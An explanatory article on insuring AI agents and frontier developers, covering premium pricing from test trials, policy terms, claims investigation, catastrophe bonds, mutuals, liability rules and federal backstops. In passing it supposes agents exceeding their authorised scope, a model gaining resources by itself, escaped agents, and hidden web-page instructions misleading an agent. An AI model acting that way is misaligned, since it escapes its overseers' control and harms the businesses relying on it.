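The system factor lowers the premium for systems with safeguards. The 15% discount here is modest compared with other insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, premiums for nuclear plants can differ by about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. An insurer can mistakenly count a safeguard twice. If the agents had their safeguards switched on during testing, the low failure rate already reflects them, and the discount should reward only what the tests couldn't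 measure, such as the quality of the staff. Double counting in the sector factor makes the premium too high. If the $50,000 came from claims against payments companies, multiplying by 1.3 charges for the sector twice.

The accumulation loading is the least reliable term. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows why an insurer can't remove accumulation risk by signing more customers. In the paper's model, each year has a probability q of a shared failure, such as a bad model update. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches q(1 − q) × (difference between the average loss in a bad year and in a normal year)², rather than zero. If customers cost $10,000 each in a normal year and $1 million each in a bad one, and q is 1%, the average cost per customer is $19,900 a year. But the standard deviation, a measure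 of how far results typically stray from the average, never falls below about $98,500. Charging 50% more wouldn't cover a swing of that size, so the insurer also needs capital, limits or reinsurance. The right loading also depends on who else the insurer covers, and an insurer with no other customers on the same AI model could reasonably charge less.

The formula suits this payments company better than a frontier developer. Xu and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent isn't insurable by itself, because its tasks vary too much for past records to predict future losses. An insurer can price cover for an agent with a defined role, limited permissions and a history of comparable jobs. A developer could therefore insure its own coding agents in one such role, but a single premium for everything its models do would be mostly guesswork.

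### What thin evidence costs

The probability of 1 in 100,000 is the 95% upper bound from 300,000 clean trials. With only 3,000 clean trials of the same agents, the bound would be 1 in 1,000, and the premium would rise a hundredfold to about $237 million, or $118 per task, which no company would pay.

The company could object that its true failure rate is probably well below the bound. A less cautious method, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. It gives a premium of about $790,000 with 300,000 trials and $79 million with 3,000 trials. Both premiums are two-thirds lower than those based on the bound, but the premium with 3,000 trials is still unaffordable.

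An insurer with thin evidence must therefore refuse cover or rely on judgement. Suppose it offers $5 million of cover a year for $2 million. Ignoring its expenses, it breaks even if the agents fail about once in 50,000 tasks. Agents that fail once in 20,000 tasks would cause about 100 losses and use up the whole limit, yet they would still have an 86% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For agents that fail once in 100,000 tasks, the chance would be 97%. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish a profitable customer from a heavily loss-making one, and the insurer is relying mostly on its opinion of the company.

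A short policy with a low limit could give the insurer better evidence of the failure rate. The company completes about 167,000 tasks in the first month, which would produce about 167 losses if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, but only one or two if it were 1 in 100,000. The insurer could learn about frequent mistakes that are soon discovered, but would learn little about rare disasters.

Errors in marking the tests can also distort the price. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a paper on financial protection for users of AI agents, gives the estimated failure rate as p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp. Here p is the true rate, fn is the share of failures that the test misses, and fp is the share of good results that it wrongly marks as failures. If p is 1 in 100,000, fn is 20% and fp is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is about 1 in 990, and the premium rises to about $239 million. False alarms cause most of the error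 because nearly all the results are good. A person should therefore check every recorded failure before the underwriter uses the estimate.

*Quantifying Trust* also proposes collateral, a deposit that lowers the premium by reducing the amount the insurer could lose. The insurer returns the deposit if no covered failure occurs. This could suit a company that has good private reasons to trust its agents but too few trials to prove they are reliable.

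### Prices from tests and prices from lawsuits

Some insurers base their prices mainly on technical tests. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re first examines how the applicant builds and updates a model, then uses the model's past performance to estimate how often it will fall short. The model's quality and stability determine the premium. Reuters' *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (2025) reports that Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, also says it can project a model's probability of failure without years of claims data.

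AIUC's founders make a stronger claim in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in their company. They describe red-teaming results as synthetic data that insurers can "plug and play" into their pricing models. But these results alone can't predict the number of losses, which also depends on the number of attacks. If 2% of attacks succeed, a company that faces 50 attacks a year should expect one loss, while one that faces 5,000 should expect 100. Munich Re's white paper has a similar gap where it proposes using the success rate of simulated privacy attacks to estimate how often losses occur.

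Xu and colleagues propose pricing each job from the agent's logs and the customer's circumstances. In their simulated portfolio, a single price for every user of a product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, while their method's price differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, and some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. But Xu and colleagues used their own rules to calculate the "true" losses, so the experiment shows how unfair a single price could be but doesn't test how well their method would predict real claims. On 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score they derived from the logs achieved 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

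Testudo relies on litigation data instead. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can give a quote within an hour from broad facts about the customer's model provider, use of AI and business. Its software scans US court records to find where liability is coming from. In Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025), Testudo ranks California and Illinois as the states with the most AI lawsuits. Testing a model could not reveal this difference in risk between states.

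Court records also have limits. A lawsuit may concern a model that the customer has since replaced, and many losses never reach court. Rajiv Dattani of AIUC thinks companies write off most small losses. The number of lawsuits can also change quickly. FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m* reports that lawsuits over generative AI rose 137% in a year, based on Testudo's data. An insurer that relied on the previous year's count would have expected fewer than half of them.

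The better method depends on what the policy covers. Testudo covers third-party claims over AI-generated output, so court records are directly relevant. They would be much less useful for the payments company, whose main risk is losing its own money. An insurer covering both kinds of loss could use tests to estimate how often the agents fail, and court records to estimate how often a failure leads to a lawsuit and how much the lawsuit costs.

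### Terms that do what price cannot

Unlike a higher premium, policy terms can make an agent safer and limit what the insurer might have to pay. For a loss of S, Xu and colleagues calculate the insured part as (1 − ρ) × min(max(S − D, 0), C), where D is the retention, C is the limit above it, and ρ is the coinsurance, or the customer's share of the loss within that limit.

Suppose that 19 of the payments company's 20 expected losses cost $20,000 each and the other costs $620,000, which keeps the average at $50,000. The table adds one term at a time and keeps the pricing factors unchanged.

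| Terms | Insurer's expected payout | Premium | Losses the company expects to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $1,000,000 | $2.37 million | None |
| $25,000 retention per loss | $595,000 | $1.41 million | $405,000 |
| The same, with a $250,000 limit per loss | $250,000 | $592,000 | $750,000 |
| The same, with 10% coinsurance | $225,000 | $533,000 | $775,000 |

The retention saves the insurer from processing 19 small claims and reduces moral hazard. The limit lowers the price further but leaves the company to bear most of the one loss it might struggle to afford. An investor should therefore check the limit before treating a low premium as a sign of safety.

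Xu and colleagues suggest that insurers offer ordinary cover for actions that can be verified from logs, such as a change to a database, and apply sublimits or coinsurance to harder-to-verify claims about a model's output.

Aggregation clauses determine whether several losses count as one. Suppose one corrupted supplier file causes 200 mistaken payments of $10,000 each. With a $25,000 retention and a $250,000 limit per loss, the insurer pays nothing if these count as 200 losses and $250,000 if they count as one. But if the file causes 20 mistaken payments of $275,000 each, the insurer pays $5 million for 20 losses and only $250,000 for one. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies specify what links losses, for example whether similar false answers caused by one bad dataset count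 as a single loss.

The trigger, the event that activates the cover, also needs precise wording. Cowbell, a US insurer, will offer a policy for small and medium-sized businesses from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy covers losses such as misdirected payments and runaway usage charges. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that its triggers include an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without required approval. The permissions a customer writes for its agents may therefore affect its cover. A company that authorises its agents to "take any action needed" would find it hard to show that they exceeded their scope, though the policy also covers inaccurate or unsafe outputs.

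Policy wording can also prevent disputes over which policy covers a loss. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) combine cyber, technology and AI cover, with preset rules for dividing a loss that falls under more than one of them. The AI policy has its own limit of $25 million or more, so AI claims don't use up the cyber cover.

Conditions require the customer to take specified precautions. Xu and colleagues found that accurate pricing only moved losses from customers to the insurer. Using the same information to decide when to intervene before a risky action cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% across 1,000 real coding runs, to which the researchers had assigned invented costs. Their rule is to intervene when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of intervening. A human check that costs $15 and catches every error isn't worth making on a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50,000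 loss, because it saves only $5 on average. It is worth making if the chance is 1 in 1,000, because the average saving is then $50. The insurer might therefore require approval for payments to new suppliers but not for every invoice.

### When to reassess

The insurer should respond to some changes before the annual renewal. The clearest example is a new model, because the 300,000 clean trials tested the old one. The insurer could lower the policy's limit until the company finishes new tests. Cancelling the cover instead would give the company a reason to keep using an older model with known weaknesses.

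Wider permissions mainly affect severity. If the agents could previously pay up to $100,000 at a time and can now pay up to $1 million, the old estimate of $50,000 per loss is no longer reliable, even if the agents make mistakes no more often than before.

A serious incident, or an unusual number of small ones, should also trigger a reassessment. A company that expects 20 losses a year will have 25 or more about one year in six by chance, so 25 losses are weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. It would almost never have 40 if the estimate were right. Writing the threshold into the policy avoids a later argument about whether a reassessment is due.

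Munich Re's white paper proposes three responses if the underlying model gets worse: pausing the cover, changing the performance threshold or adjusting the fee. A pause protects the insurer but leaves the customer uninsured just when failure has become more likely. The customer should at least ask for enough notice to hand the work back to people. Bloomberg Law advises buyers to check whether a policy covers systems with greater autonomy that they might deploy before it expires.

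Trout and colleagues want insurers to notice these changes by getting usage data from model providers and cloud companies, much as motor insurers use devices that record how people drive. The data could show which model version a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, how often its agents take high-impact actions, and whether a customer-support agent has started giving financial advice. If the payments company's use grew from 2 million tasks to 5 million, the insurer could raise the premium in proportion, to about $5.9 million.

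A provider whose model caused a loss may be reluctant to hand over usage data that counts against it, so the contracts should set the terms of access in advance. When the applicant is the developer, the usage data comes from the company under assessment, so someone independent has to check it.

Trout and colleagues recommend a schedule of tests and audits similar to AIUC-1's, possibly with two rounds of audits and time between them to fix problems. A customer that didn't fix the problems could face a higher price or lose its cover. At renewal, a year of the agents' real work can be better evidence than the original trials. If the company had five losses in 2 million tasks, the observed loss rate would be 1 in 400,000, provided the company noticed every failure and the agents didn't change. But useful claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters.

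### From incident to claim

Suppose the company's agents mistake credit notes for invoices and pay $600,000 to suppliers that owed the company money. Several suppliers then go bankrupt. Someone first has to stop the agents, restore an earlier version and try to recall the payments. Cyber insurers already keep a hotline and a list of approved lawyers and investigators for emergencies. Lawyers usually can't shut down a misbehaving agent, so Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to add specialists who can.

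The insurer then has to decide whether the policy covers the loss. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the company gets paid only if the fault lay in its own set-up. To win its claim, the company may have to argue that it made the mistake itself, which could weaken its defence if a customer later sues for negligence.

Investigators can test whether the model or the company's set-up caused a mistake by giving the model the same documents without the company's instructions and software. If the model alone makes the same mistake in 70 of 100 attempts, the fault probably lies with the model. If it does so in 2, the company's set-up is the more likely cause. If it does so in 30, both probably contributed, and the policy needs a rule for dividing the loss.

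This test works only if the provider still offers the same version of the model and the company kept its logs. The logs should include the agents' inputs, actions and software versions, and copies of any outside material they read, because a web page with hidden instructions may change before anyone investigates. Examining the model's internal workings might one day help, but Trout and colleagues don't expect that to be practical soon. Few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation.

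An insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies, so missing logs can hurt the insurer. It may therefore make complete logs a condition of cover. The customer should then ask for wording that lets the insurer refuse a claim only if the missing logs matter to that claim. Chubb warns that complicated evidence may raise the cost of defending AI claims, and advises companies to rehearse a claim before renewing their policies. A rehearsal could reveal that nobody is saving the necessary logs.

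A good investigation also looks for the causes of the agents' mistake. An error described as "the agent hallucinated" could come from bad training data, a malicious document or unclear instructions, and each needs a different remedy. Investigators should also ask whether managers ignored warnings from earlier tests or whether reviewers had stopped checking. Those findings would help most to prevent another loss, but they are the most damaging in court. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that fear of liability leads companies to hide what investigators find.

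Insurers can make this problem worse by raising premiums when a company reports a near miss. Suppose the agents almost pay a forged invoice, and reporting it would add $200,000 to the company's next premium. If the company stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the insurer finds out and refuses a $2 million claim, so silence costs it $100,000 on average. A company that considers only the money would not report the incident. An insurer that promised not to raise the premium for near misses reported within ten days would give up some income but learn about weaknesses before they caused a claim.

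Trout and colleagues recommend an anonymous government database, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They also suggest making a structured report a condition of settling major claims. This condition could force a company to choose between having its claim paid and protecting itself in court, so they also want governments to change the rules on liability and court disclosure. In the meantime, an insurer could ask for a record of what the agents did and when, without opinions about who was at fault.

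## Covering losses too large for private insurers

An insurer that prices a policy well still needs enough money to pay the claim. National Law Review reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity (the total amount that insurers can commit to paying) or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

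Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that one of five developers causes a $100 billion loss. These figures are invented, but Hurricane Katrina caused more damage than that, an estimated $125 billion. The average cost would be $1 billion a year, or $200 million per developer. Anthropic took less than two days, on average, to earn that much in the first nine months of 2026. But a fund that collected $1 billion a year would hold only $10 billion after ten years, and there is about a 10% chance that the loss would happen before then.

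Somebody therefore has to commit the rest of the $100 billion in advance. If investors wanted 5% a year on top of the expected loss in return for the risk, the total cost would rise to $6 billion a year, or $1.2 billion per developer. A rich developer might still pay that, but it would have to find investors willing to risk $100 billion on a handful of companies. Insurers can usually use the same capital to back many risks, because a hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan rarely happen in the same year, but an AI catastrophe could produce claims under many kinds of policy at once. Trout and colleagues add that a crash in AI shares would hurt the investments of even those insurers with no AI customers.

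A few developers might be able to pay such a claim themselves. Anthropic's liquid funds of about $132 billion would cover it if the company didn't also need the money for computing. Lawyers call a company that can't pay what it owes "judgment-proof". Its victims aren't fully compensated, and it has no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm that exceeds its assets.

### An insurer owned by the developers

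Each frontier developer would pay premiums to a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. The mutual would pay claims when a member caused a catastrophe, and could ask every member for more money if it ran short. Trout and colleagues consider this arrangement promising and point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual whose inspections help the American nuclear industry police itself.

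The mutual's own engineers would inspect the developers. Each member would want the others inspected strictly, because every member would help pay for the others' failures. The mutual could also fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone, since its competitors would benefit too.

But a mutual with five members can't spread risk as widely as an insurer with thousands of customers. If it could ask each member for up to $5 billion, it would raise at most $25 billion, and it would be asking just after a catastrophe that might have cut every developer's revenue. Members would have to reveal their security weaknesses to an organisation their competitors partly own, and might agree to be lenient with one another. An investor in a careful developer would also need to assess the other members, because the developer would owe a share of their losses.

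Developers probably won't form a mutual unless the law pushes them to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends requiring a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks but not routine ones. The rule would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by one company that cover only that company, because a company insured this way still carries its own risk. Trout works for AIUC but states in the paper that AIUC did not fund it.

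### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting them from natural disasters to AI:

1. A developer sets up a separate company, and investors pay money into it.
2. That company keeps the money in safe assets while the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon.
3. If no catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.
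4. If an event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, some or all of the money goes towards the claims and the investors lose it.

The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. The coupon would have to cover that loss plus four to six times as much for taking an unfamiliar risk, for a total of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article projects that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but $5 billion would cover only 5% of the loss in the earlier example.

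The bond's trigger can take several forms. A bond that pays when a court awards damages is accurate but slow. One that pays after a measurable event, such as a model gaining more than a set amount of resources by itself, is faster but might pay when there is no harm or fail to pay when there is. One that pays when industry-wide AI losses pass a threshold avoids arguments over which developer was responsible, but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. The article suggests setting money aside after a measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

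The article proposes rewarding safety by raising or lowering each developer's coupon according to a "Catastrophic Risk Index" based on independent assessments and audits. Like other ratings, the index would have problems with weighting and missing loss data. Trout and colleagues also point out that developers know far more about their risks than investors do, so someone must still do the expensive work of assessing those risks.

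Investors would probably lose money on AI bonds just as their technology shares fell, which makes these bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. The article argues that if AI bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, that would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors can't judge the risk or already own too many AI shares.

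### Changing who is liable

How much a mutual or liability insurer pays depends on what the developer legally owes. Under the usual negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, however great the harm. Under strict liability, which already applies to activities such as blasting with dynamite, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Trout and colleagues argue that strict liability for certain catastrophes would lead insurers to focus on the technology's risks instead of the chances of winning in court.

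Liability can also be exclusive, meaning that victims can sue only one designated party. If that party were the developer, victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would know which policy had to pay. However, victims could not sue a power company that gave an agent reckless permissions, so the company would have less reason to be careful. The developer could still try to recover money from the company, for instance under a contract.

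Neither rule helps once the damages exceed the developer's assets. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other frontier developers pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each one is. To prevent moral hazard, they would normally pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, agreeing on safety practices and perhaps forming mutual insurers.

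In the $100 billion example, if the responsible developer could pay only $20 billion, the other four would owe $80 billion, which could bankrupt some of them too. The suggested measures of risk are also crude. Friedman mentions computing power, model size and revenue from AI, none of which measures how well a company controls its systems. A large developer could owe more than a small one even if it were more careful.

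In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that courts act before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, a court would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the victim's harm. The award would reflect the risk of the much larger harm, which no company could pay for.

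In a hypothetical case, releasing a model with a safety weakness creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 million. The same weakness has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that costs its victims $50 million. For the developer's expected payments to cover the catastrophic risk, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, because a 1% chance of paying $1 billion is an expected cost of $10 million.

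The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. An estimated chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 would support an award of $10 billion, while an estimate of 1 in a million would support only $100 million. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current US law greatly limits punitive damages, so the proposal would require legal change. Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages could help insurers, so the proposal would also conflict with attempts to make liability easier to insure.

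Developers might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would give most weight to harms whose prevention also reduces the larger risk. The Institute for Law & AI notes that some catastrophes may come without any near misses. A huge penalty would give developers more reason to hide near misses.

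Weil also wants to make developers buy liability insurance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that insurers would assess developers more honestly than verifiers the developers choose, because insurers would risk their own capital. The shortage of insurance capacity limits this idea. A law requiring $10 billion of cover when insurers would sell only $50 million would in effect ban frontier development. If the law required only $50 million, insurers would have little reason to investigate the risk of catastrophes.

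### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 in response to a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of coverage for a nuclear accident. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the third layer.

Reactor operators pay for the industry's layer of coverage only after an accident. Operators that had nothing to do with the accident also pay, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Insurers inspect the plants they cover, and a federal regulator licenses and inspects all of them.

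The Act also limits what the operator and its suppliers owe for an accident to roughly the sum of the first two layers, or $13.5 billion. For losses above that limit, Congress has committed to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, but the Act doesn't guarantee a particular sum. After a $100 billion accident, most of the victims' compensation would depend on a later decision by Congress.

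People disagree about whether Price-Anderson subsidizes reactor operators. Trout and colleagues contrast it with a "straight subsidy" and report that it has brought the government modest net revenue. Critics can reply that the limit on liability relieves operators of a cost. If an operator had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident (a deliberately exaggerated figure), the limit would reduce its expected liability by $865 million a year, even in years without an accident, though the operator couldn't have paid the full $100 billion anyway. The government's revenue so far is weak evidence that the limit costs nothing, because an insurer that charges too little also makes a profit until its first large claim.

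The industry layer would be harder to copy for AI. The nuclear industry divides its $13 billion among dozens of reactors, while five AI developers splitting the same amount would owe $2.6 billion each. Electricity customers would still need power after an accident at one plant, but after an AI catastrophe, customers might abandon every developer's models and governments might order all the developers to stop.

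### The terrorism insurance programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, insurers withdrew terrorism cover they had been selling. Trout and colleagues put the direct losses and lost output at about $150 billion in today's money, of which damaged property made up only $42 billion. Without terrorism cover, airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans. Planes stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped.

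Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, 2026). After a large attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, then a share of its losses above that, and the government pays the rest. For example, an insurer with $6 billion of claims, a $1 billion deductible and a 20% share would pay $2 billion, and the government would pay $4 billion. If total losses stay below a threshold set by law, the government must recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on businesses' later insurance premiums.

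This brought insurers back into the market, but Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it also created moral hazard. The scheme doesn't make the companies that create the risk pay for one another's failures, as the nuclear scheme does. An AI version could make unrelated businesses, such as bakeries, pay a surcharge because a developer had lost control of a model.

The existing federal terrorism insurance programme would probably not pay for an incident like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, however large, because it covers cyberattacks only if the government certifies them as terrorism. The programme is due to lapse in 2027, according to SC Media's *Renewed terrorism insurance law should include federal cyber insurance backstop*, so Congress will have to decide whether to renew or change it.

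Carpenter and colleagues want to copy a cheaper part of the programme, its yearly "data call", in which the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and insurers must estimate what they and the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Insurers could use a similar exercise for AI to learn how many of their policies one model failure would affect, but not how likely that failure is.

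### How the layers would fit together

The arrangements can be combined. The table splits the $100 billion loss among them, using invented amounts and the most optimistic initial estimate for catastrophe bonds.

| Source of money | Amount | When it arrives | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurers | $0.5 billion | After they accept the claim or lose in court | Exclusions |
| Catastrophe bonds | $0.5 billion | After the trigger, perhaps following a court case | Whether the event meets the definition |
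| The responsible developer | $20 billion | As it sells its assets | Whether lenders have a prior claim |
| Four other developers, up to $5 billion each | $20 billion | After the mutual asks for it | Whether they are still solvent |
| The government | $59 billion | When the law or Congress releases it | Whether it made a firm promise |

If the government made no promise, victims would bear the $59 billion. A regulator can use a table like this to see how much of a developer's risk the public already carries. A lender should check whether the developer would have to pay the mutual before repaying its loans.

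### The argument over a federal backstop

In 2026 several groups called for the US government to provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses above a set level. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress prepare one modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Developers and insurers would pay first. The report recommends starting by collecting data on incidents, because Congress can't otherwise know how large the backstop should be.

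CSIS also wants the law to specify in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024. Fathom, the non-profit behind California's SB 813, funded the CSIS report, which also recommends licensing independent verification organizations.

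Trout and colleagues also favour a backstop in which private companies bear the first losses, and suggest that the government could demand security measures and premiums in return. It could also share summary results from classified tests of models, which no private insurer could produce. Many of the co-authors work for insurers, brokers or AI developers that could benefit, though the paper says that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Hindustan Times reported in October that some unnamed industry officials had also called for a government backstop.

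Much of the criticism was about the supposed insurance crisis more than the backstop. CSIS quotes two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a specialist market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures dismissed the warnings by Trout and colleagues as part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. A market for $50 million policies could grow without government help, as Abraham and Sharkey expect, and still be far too small to cover a $100 billion loss.

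A liability shield is a law that reduces what developers owe. In March the White House proposed protecting developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported in October that some people in government and industry opposed a shield because the threat of liability makes developers manage their risks. The government could provide a backstop without a shield by compensating victims and then recovering what it can from the developer. The Price-Anderson Act combines a backstop with a shield, so a close copy would face the same objection. Mondaq expected none of the competing bills in Congress to advance soon.

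CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists were right, because it would never have to pay. But even if no one makes a claim, a developer that expects the government to cover its largest losses may spend less on preventing them, and its lenders may charge it less interest. Trout and colleagues reply that companies already have some reason to rely on the government, because it can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A formal promise at least lets the government charge for its help and set conditions, though the government needs inspectors able to enforce them.

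### Harm that money cannot repair

None of these schemes could compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. A far smaller catastrophe could also destroy the companies, markets and courts they depend on. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, 160 times the loss in the example.

Financial schemes can reduce the chance of such a disaster only indirectly, by encouraging precautions against smaller losses that also work against larger ones. AI Frontiers claims that its bonds would make extinction-level scenarios less likely in this way. The claim is plausible for some safeguards. An insurer that requires a developer to detect and stop escaped agents quickly could prevent both a $10 million breach and something far worse. But a developer can eliminate defamation claims over its chatbot without making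 its research models any easier to stop.

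## Whether insurance makes the insured safer

An insurer that would lose money on a developer's mistakes has a reason to demand precautions the developer would otherwise skip. But insurance also creates moral hazard, and legal scholars have argued for years about which effect is usually larger.

### Insurers as private regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments can. Their shorter version for the Cato Institute describes several methods. Insurers can refuse to cover bad risks, which matters most when people can't proceed without insurance, such as homebuyers who need a mortgage. They can also offer discounts for precautions. Car insurers often took 20% off for owners who fitted LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Pollution insurers send engineers to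 inspect landfills. Insurers also pay for research and write standards, and they developed many of the fire-safety codes that builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted.

LoJack also helps explain why an insurer may want more safety than its customers do. Thieves can't tell which cars have the transmitter, so each transmitter protects other people's cars too. An owner has no reason to pay to protect those cars, but an insurer that covers many of them does. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, while a government agency doesn't pay for the harm its mistakes cause.

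Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, call this idea the "regulation thesis" and think its supporters claim too much. In their view, most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance itself creates, so it shouldn't count as preventing losses. According to Trout, they see even deductibles more as an absence of insurance than as a safety tool. Trout replies that a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests.

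A hypothetical developer has a 4% chance each year of a $100 million claim. A better containment system would cost $1.5 million a year and cut the chance to 2%.

| Situation | Developer's yearly saving from the system | Does it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and the developer could pay the whole claim | $2 million | Yes |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance at a premium that reflects the risk | $2 million | Yes |
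| No insurance, and the developer could pay only $40 million | $0.8 million | No |
| The same developer, with compulsory full insurance at a premium that reflects the risk | $2 million | Yes |

The first three rows fit Abraham and Schwarcz's view, because accurate pricing only restores a precaution that insurance had removed. In the last two rows, insurance adds a precaution that the developer would have skipped. This insurance has to be compulsory, because a developer that can lose only $40 million won't choose to buy $100 million of cover. Trout accepts that insurers can make companies safer only where something else has already made them too careless.

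### The historical evidence

In the 1890s electricity was a new cause of fires, and property insurers paid for much of the damage. They backed Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites such insurer-funded standards as an example of insurers helping society adopt a new technology safely. Insurers probably did prevent some fires by paying for tests that no single household would have funded. But it is hard to say how many, because manufacturers were also learning to make better equipment, and those with safe products had the most reason to submit them for testing.

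Anaesthetists used insurers' records to learn from accidents. In the 1980s their American professional society began collecting closed malpractice claims from many insurers and looking for patterns in how patients had died or suffered brain damage. Many cases involved breathing problems that better monitoring might have caught, and the profession adopted monitoring standards. Most of the doctors already had malpractice cover, so the later improvement in safety can't be explained by careful doctors buying insurance. However, the insurers mainly supplied data, which doctors analysed. Devices that measure blood oxygen also came into wide use at about the same time. The method needs many similar injuries to study, which frontier AI developers don't yet have.

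After American states made employers liable for workers' injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Machinery also improved over that period, so insurers did not cause the whole decline. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that basing each employer's premium on its own past claims improved safety, especially at larger firms. A large employer has enough injuries each year for better precautions to lower its premium, but an AI developer that might cause one catastrophe in 50 years would have too few claims for this to work.

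Nuclear power is a closer comparison for rare disasters. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades their operators, and the mutual insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL insures only INPO members, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. Engineers' safety reports can change a plant's premium by about 40%. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, while each plant has produced more energy.

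The scheme covers practically the whole American industry, so selection can't explain much of that fall, but there is also no uninsured group to compare it with. Federal regulation also became stricter after the accident. INPO relied mainly on pressure from other operators and less on the regulator, though it once forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trout acknowledges that Three Mile Island happened even though its operator had liability cover from another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers. He takes this as evidence that mutuals are better than ordinary insurers at solving an industry's shared problems.

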